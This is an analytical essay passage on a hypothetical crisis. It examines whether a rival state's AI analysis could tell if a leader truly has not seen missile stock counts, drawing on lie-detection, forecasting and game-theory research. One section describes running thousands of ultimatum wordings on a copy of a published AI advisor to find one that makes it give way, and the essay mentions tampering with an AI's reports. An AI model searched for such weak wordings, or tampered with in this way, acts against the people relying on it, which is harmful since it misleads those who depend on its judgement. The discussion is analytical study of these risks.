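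The rival could also examine the leader's statement "I have not seen the figures" for signs of lying. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tested AI models on text, video and sound, puts human accuracy at about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies by computer and found an average accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 models when half the statements were lies. Trained people who score statements by hand reach about 70%.

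If the detector is equally good at recognising lies and truths, a true statement is 74.4/25.6, or about 2.9, times as likely to pass as a false one. A rival that was 10% sure of the leader's ignorance would become 24% sure, still short of the 40% that deters it. The detector would have to be right about 86% of the time to make the rival 40% sure. Running it on ten speeches would help less than it seems to, because a manner of speaking that caused one error would probably cause others.

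Even 74.4% may be too high for a case like this. Only 36 of the 289 research reports used statements that researchers could fully verify, and about two fifths involved fake reviews. Accuracy fell by almost five percentage points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset, and some earlier studies found that it fell to chance when the subject changed. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes results only slightly above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80% for real trials. The trials look like the closest match to a leader under pressure, but researchers often infer who lied in court from the verdict, so a model may be learning what judges find convincing.

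Large language models did slightly worse than simpler statistical methods in Loconte and colleagues' analysis, by 1.2 points. Researchers had mostly asked the models for a verdict without training them for the task. The review's literature search ended in March 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. Loconte and colleagues attribute the limit on performance mainly to poor data, and a government with thousands of verified lies from its own interrogations might exceed it.

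Even with better detection, the rival would have to allow for a leader who had prepared for it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* notes that liars adjust their behaviour to their audience, which makes fixed signs of lying less reliable. The leader could also ask an aide who had never seen the count to write the statement. The aide would be writing honestly, so the rival could look for signs of lying only in the leader's voice and face.

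### Forecasting the reply

The rival could ask its AI how likely the leader is to refuse, without first working out what the leader knows. AI forecasting has improved quickly. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, a bot using a Claude model ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. This put it in the top 3%, while a bot using a Gemini model had placed in the top 6% in summer 2025. But the Claude bot also ranked 33rd against just the 54 people who had forecast more than 75% of the questions.

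The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, concludes that the best AI models probably now forecast as well as superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records.

AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, but these results don't show it far ahead of them. *The copier line* also reports that on ForecastBench's market questions, where forecasters could see the current market price, none of the 527 human and AI forecasters demonstrably beat that price. The rival would have no such price for the leader's reply. The contests also average scores over many questions, whereas the rival has one ultimatum to send. Most of the events forecast in the contests don't depend on an opponent who is trying to defeat the forecast.

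A forecaster also needs to find out when it was wrong. The rival can learn whether the leader will refuse only by sending the ultimatum, so if its AI predicts a refusal and the rival stays quiet, the prediction is never tested. An AI that predicts refusal too often could go uncorrected for decades.

### What the choice not to know reveals

The rival can analyse the decision to withhold the stock reports. Suppose one country in five has a shortage, and that governments with a shortage order reports withheld 60% of the time, while other governments do so 20% of the time. The order then triples the odds of a shortage, raising the probability from 20% to 43%. A second hostile neighbour with no spy in the depot could learn a good deal from the order.

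The rival in the island crisis already has the count, so it would study the order for signs of what the leader suspects. On the earlier figures, a leader who thinks a shortage more likely than not will concede. If the timing and wording of the order showed that the leader already thought this, the ultimatum might succeed even though the leader had never read a report.

People often fail to follow this kind of reasoning to its end. In *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) ran an experiment with 402 participants in Düsseldorf. Each played one of six workers whose productivity ranged from 200 to 607, and everyone knew the six values. Workers could pay to reveal their productivity and earn a wage equal to it, or stay silent and earn the average productivity of all the silent workers.

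In theory, everyone except the least productive worker should reveal, by the same reasoning that leads silent students to reveal their grades. But when revealing cost 100 and participants had to work this out without seeing one another's choices, only 55% of those who should have revealed did so, and none of the 11 groups reached the predicted result. When revealing cost only 28 and participants could see the others' choices, 95% of those who should have revealed did so.

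This shows that people struggle to predict several steps of other people's reasoning, but not how they interpret silence, because a formula set the wages and nobody played the employer. Benndorf and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Jin and colleagues (2021), in which people who had to interpret silence were not suspicious enough of it, and those who had withheld bad news benefited. Feedback brought the interpreters' behavior closer to what the theory predicts.

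A government might try to hide its worry about missiles by also withholding reports on boots and blankets. A busy human analyst might not ask why it had chosen those three subjects, but an AI that made no such mistakes would detect the worry by comparing the list with what an unworried government would have chosen. However, even a perfect reasoner could infer nothing about the government's worries from a standing list of closed subjects that every new leader receives.

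A perfect reasoner would also not treat all silence as proof of guilt. In the disclosure models, some people are silent because they have nothing to tell, and a reasoner that knew how common they were would allow for them correctly. An honest leader has more to fear from an analyst who has just learned that silence is suspicious and now suspects everyone who is silent.

### What a copy of the advisor reveals

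If the government publishes its advisor's weights and instructions, the rival can run a copy and send it practice ultimatums. If the advisor is a commercial model, the rival may not even need the weights, since it might rent the same model and add the published instructions. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) sets out what such a test assumes: the copy must run the same computation as the original and be unable to tell the simulation from reality. The second condition is hard to meet for an advisor that reads the day's naval reports.

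*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to run a copy of the other. In its main example, Alice must decide whether to trust a company's AI with $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000, but the company could have told it to steal the money. If Alice has no way to check, she refuses. If she can run a copy of the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times in six and otherwise trusts the company without checking. The company then cheats only 7% of the time, and both sides are better off on average than if she had no way to check.

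The leader and the rival disagree about which outcome is best, so the island is closer to another of their examples. There, the player who might run the copy normally gets 2 and the other player gets 1. The other player could get 2 by making a different move, but only if the first player knew about it in advance and responded. If running the copy takes no resources, the other player makes that move and the player who ran the copy gets 1. On the island, a leader facing an ultimatum would normally concede. If the rival knows that the advisor will refuse, it won't issue the ultimatum, so the rival's power to run a copy helps the leader.

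The advisor does not have to refuse every time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers AI systems that make some choices at random. If a system plays rock-paper-scissors by drawing each move at random, an opponent who runs a copy of it learns only that each move has a one-in-three chance. The government could similarly tell its advisor to refuse 41% of the time, which is just enough to deter the rival, using a random number that the hardware draws after the ultimatum arrives. If the rival threatened anyway, the leader's expected loss would be about 4.2, compared with 6 if the advisor were certain to refuse.

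Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues found a problem with such checks in a version of the trust game. The company lowers its AI's honesty to the least that Alice will accept after checking, about 83%. Alice's expected profit is then too small to pay for the check, so she stops checking and the deal falls through. A rival facing an advisor that refuses 41% of the time would also gain almost nothing by running the copy. If running it took even a little money or effort, the rival might not do it, and could then go on believing that the advisor was soft.

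Publishing also lets the rival search for weaknesses. Suppose the advisor would give way to one in a thousand wordings of an ultimatum. A rival with no copy of the advisor has a 0.1% chance of choosing such a wording for its single ultimatum, while one that can try 5,000 independent wordings on a copy has a 99% chance of finding one that works. A short program that blocked every withdrawal order until 1 March would not have this weakness, because it would not read the wording.

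The rival could search for demands the advisor will accept as well as words that will persuade it. Suppose the advisor accepts any demand that would take up to 2 from the leader and refuses anything larger, and that the rival gains whatever the leader loses. If the rival knows nothing about this limit and thinks it equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 3, it would lose on average by making any demand. For example, if it demands 1, it has a two-in-three chance of gaining 1 and a one-in-three chance of being refused and losing 6. If the government publishes the advisor, the rival sees the limit and demands exactly 2.

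The result is different if the advisor's limit is zero and the rival thinks the advisor is soft. Publishing would then save the leader a loss of 3 from conceding. Governments should therefore publish firm advisors and hide flexible ones. But if every government with a firm advisor published it, a rival that draws full inferences from silence would take secrecy as a sign of flexibility. A government could partly avoid this by publishing the part of its advisor that handles ultimatums about the island and keeping secret the part that negotiates over fishing rights and everything else.

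### Whether better analysis favours the honest

A rival with superhuman analysis sounds like bad news for any leader who claims to be ignorant. There is a good argument that it would be bad news only for liars. It has four premises:

1. Leaders who have looked and leaders who have not leave at least slightly different evidence.
2. Better analysis can detect more of the difference.
3. The rival knows how often each kind of leader would leave each kind of evidence.
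4. The rival acts on what its analysis finds.

If all four are true, better analysis should on average make the rival more confident of the truth. An honest leader could then prove ignorance more easily to a more capable rival.

*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proves that new evidence cannot, on average, lower an observer's belief in the truth. In its example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show a five one time in five instead of one time in six. If the die is loaded, a single throw will still show another number 80% of the time, which lowers her suspicion to 9.6%. A five, which comes up the other 20% of the time, raises it to 11.8%. The average is 10.06%, slightly above where she started.

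*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) adds that when two people disagree, each expects a more informative test to bring the other closer to their own view. A leader who knows that they are ignorant should therefore want the rival to have the most informative test possible. The table shows how much this could matter if the rival starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the leader is ignorant. It assumes that the test is equally accurate for ignorant and informed leaders.

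| Accuracy of the test | Rival's belief in ignorance after a pass | Rival's average belief if the leader is ignorant | Chance that an ignorant leader deters the rival | Chance that an informed leader deters the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.4% | 24% | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 92% | 91% | 99% | 1% |

An honest leader gains nothing from passing a test as accurate as today's typical lie detector, because the rival would still be less than 40% confident that the leader is telling the truth. If the test is 99% accurate, the rival will nearly always believe an honest leader and disbelieve a lying one.

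A leader has less reason to welcome the test if the rival already sees a 50% chance that the leader is ignorant, because the rival would then hold back without it. If the leader is in fact ignorant, a test that is 74.4% accurate would raise the rival's belief in that ignorance to 62% on average, but the leader would have a 26% chance of failing and receiving an ultimatum. The theorem is about average belief, while the leader's safety depends on whether the rival's belief stays above 40%. A mediocre test therefore leaves this leader worse off than no test, and only a very good one does almost no harm.

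### Lucky guesses and staged evidence

A leader who has not been told something may still appear to know it. They might ask an ally for air-defence missiles because of a speech they heard, in the same week the depots happened to run low. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) gives a limit on how likely such coincidences are to mislead. The chance that evidence will favour a false claim over the truth by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. For the ratio of 38 from the 20 decisions, that limit is 2.6%.

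Suppose the rival starts out 90% sure that the leader is ignorant. To become 60% sure that the leader knows, it would need evidence that favours knowledge by a factor of 13.5. Evidence that strong can arise for at most about 7% of ignorant leaders. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that Ville's inequality keeps such a limit in force however long the observer watches and whenever it stops, so the rival could check every morning for years, stop on the most incriminating day, and still wrongly suspect no more than that share of ignorant leaders.

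The limit applies to evidence the rival weighs as a whole. A superhuman analyst could invent a hundred theories about how a guilty leader behaves and report only the one that fits best. If each theory had an independent 7% chance of fitting an innocent leader, the analyst would find at least one that fit almost any innocent leader. Its skill at finding patterns would then make it less reliable, unless the rival fixed the theories in advance or made it count the ones that failed.

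Staged evidence undermines the assumption that the rival knows how often informed and ignorant leaders leave each kind of evidence. Suppose 90% of ignorant leaders show a certain pattern of decisions, compared with 15% of informed ones, a ratio of 6. If half of the remaining informed leaders learned to fake it, 57.5% of informed leaders would show it and the ratio would drop to about 1.6. A rival unaware of the fakes would believe too many liars. If it knew about them, seeing the pattern would raise its belief that a leader was ignorant from 10% to only 15%, so honest leaders would also find it harder to be believed.

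Kartik and colleagues find that better outside information reduces the benefit of faking, because the receiver will partly see through it. If faking has drawbacks of its own, there should then be less of it. But the leader's government may also have superhuman analysis. It could build its own detector, test rehearsals of the leader's speeches and decisions against it, and keep the versions that pass. The rival's chance of detecting faking therefore depends on how its system compares with the other government's, and that chance might not rise even if the rival's system improves every year.

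Better analysis may also make governments less open. Kartik and colleagues show that when a test costs something to take, fewer people volunteer for it as it becomes more informative. Those who drop out are borderline cases who had hoped to pass for better than they were. A leader with only a vague idea of the stocks might avoid a test that could distinguish a vague idea from no knowledge at all. An earlier version of the paper, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), shows that if disclosure is costly, a receiver with better outside information can end up worse off because others disclose less. A government that expected the rival's AI to discover the truth anyway might see no point in admitting inspectors.

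### When the rival's leader doubts the answer

The rival could correctly conclude that the leader has not seen the count and still not be deterred. If the advisor has inferred the shortage from supply flights, it may recommend withdrawal even though the leader knows nothing. A good analyst would discover that too, and would advise the rival to send the ultimatum. Better analysis makes only true claims more convincing, and the claim that the leader will refuse is false in this case.

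The rival's leader must also trust the AI's report. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time when it works properly, and it reports that the other side's leader is ignorant. The rival's leader thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI is broken or that the other side has tampered with it, in which case it would report ignorance whatever the truth. The report is then only about 3.2 times as likely if the other side's leader is ignorant as it is if that leader knows. If the rival's leader initially saw a 10% chance of ignorance, the report would raise it to 26%. To raise it above 40%, the rival's leader would have to put the chance of a worthless report below about 16%.

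People do not always use such systems well, even when the systems work. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an accurate lie-detection model less accurate, and others in which people relied too much on an algorithm's advice. A head of government who has spent thirty years judging opponents in person might well prefer that experience to a system's probability estimate.

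The rival's leader is also likely to doubt one kind of report more than the other. A report that the leader is ignorant is a reason to give up the island, which is what a system under the leader's control would recommend. A report that the leader has looked is a reason to go ahead, and nobody would suspect the leader's side of planting it. If the rival's leader discounts only the unwelcome reports, better analysis will expose more leaders who lie about not having looked, but it will do little for a leader who kept to the order.
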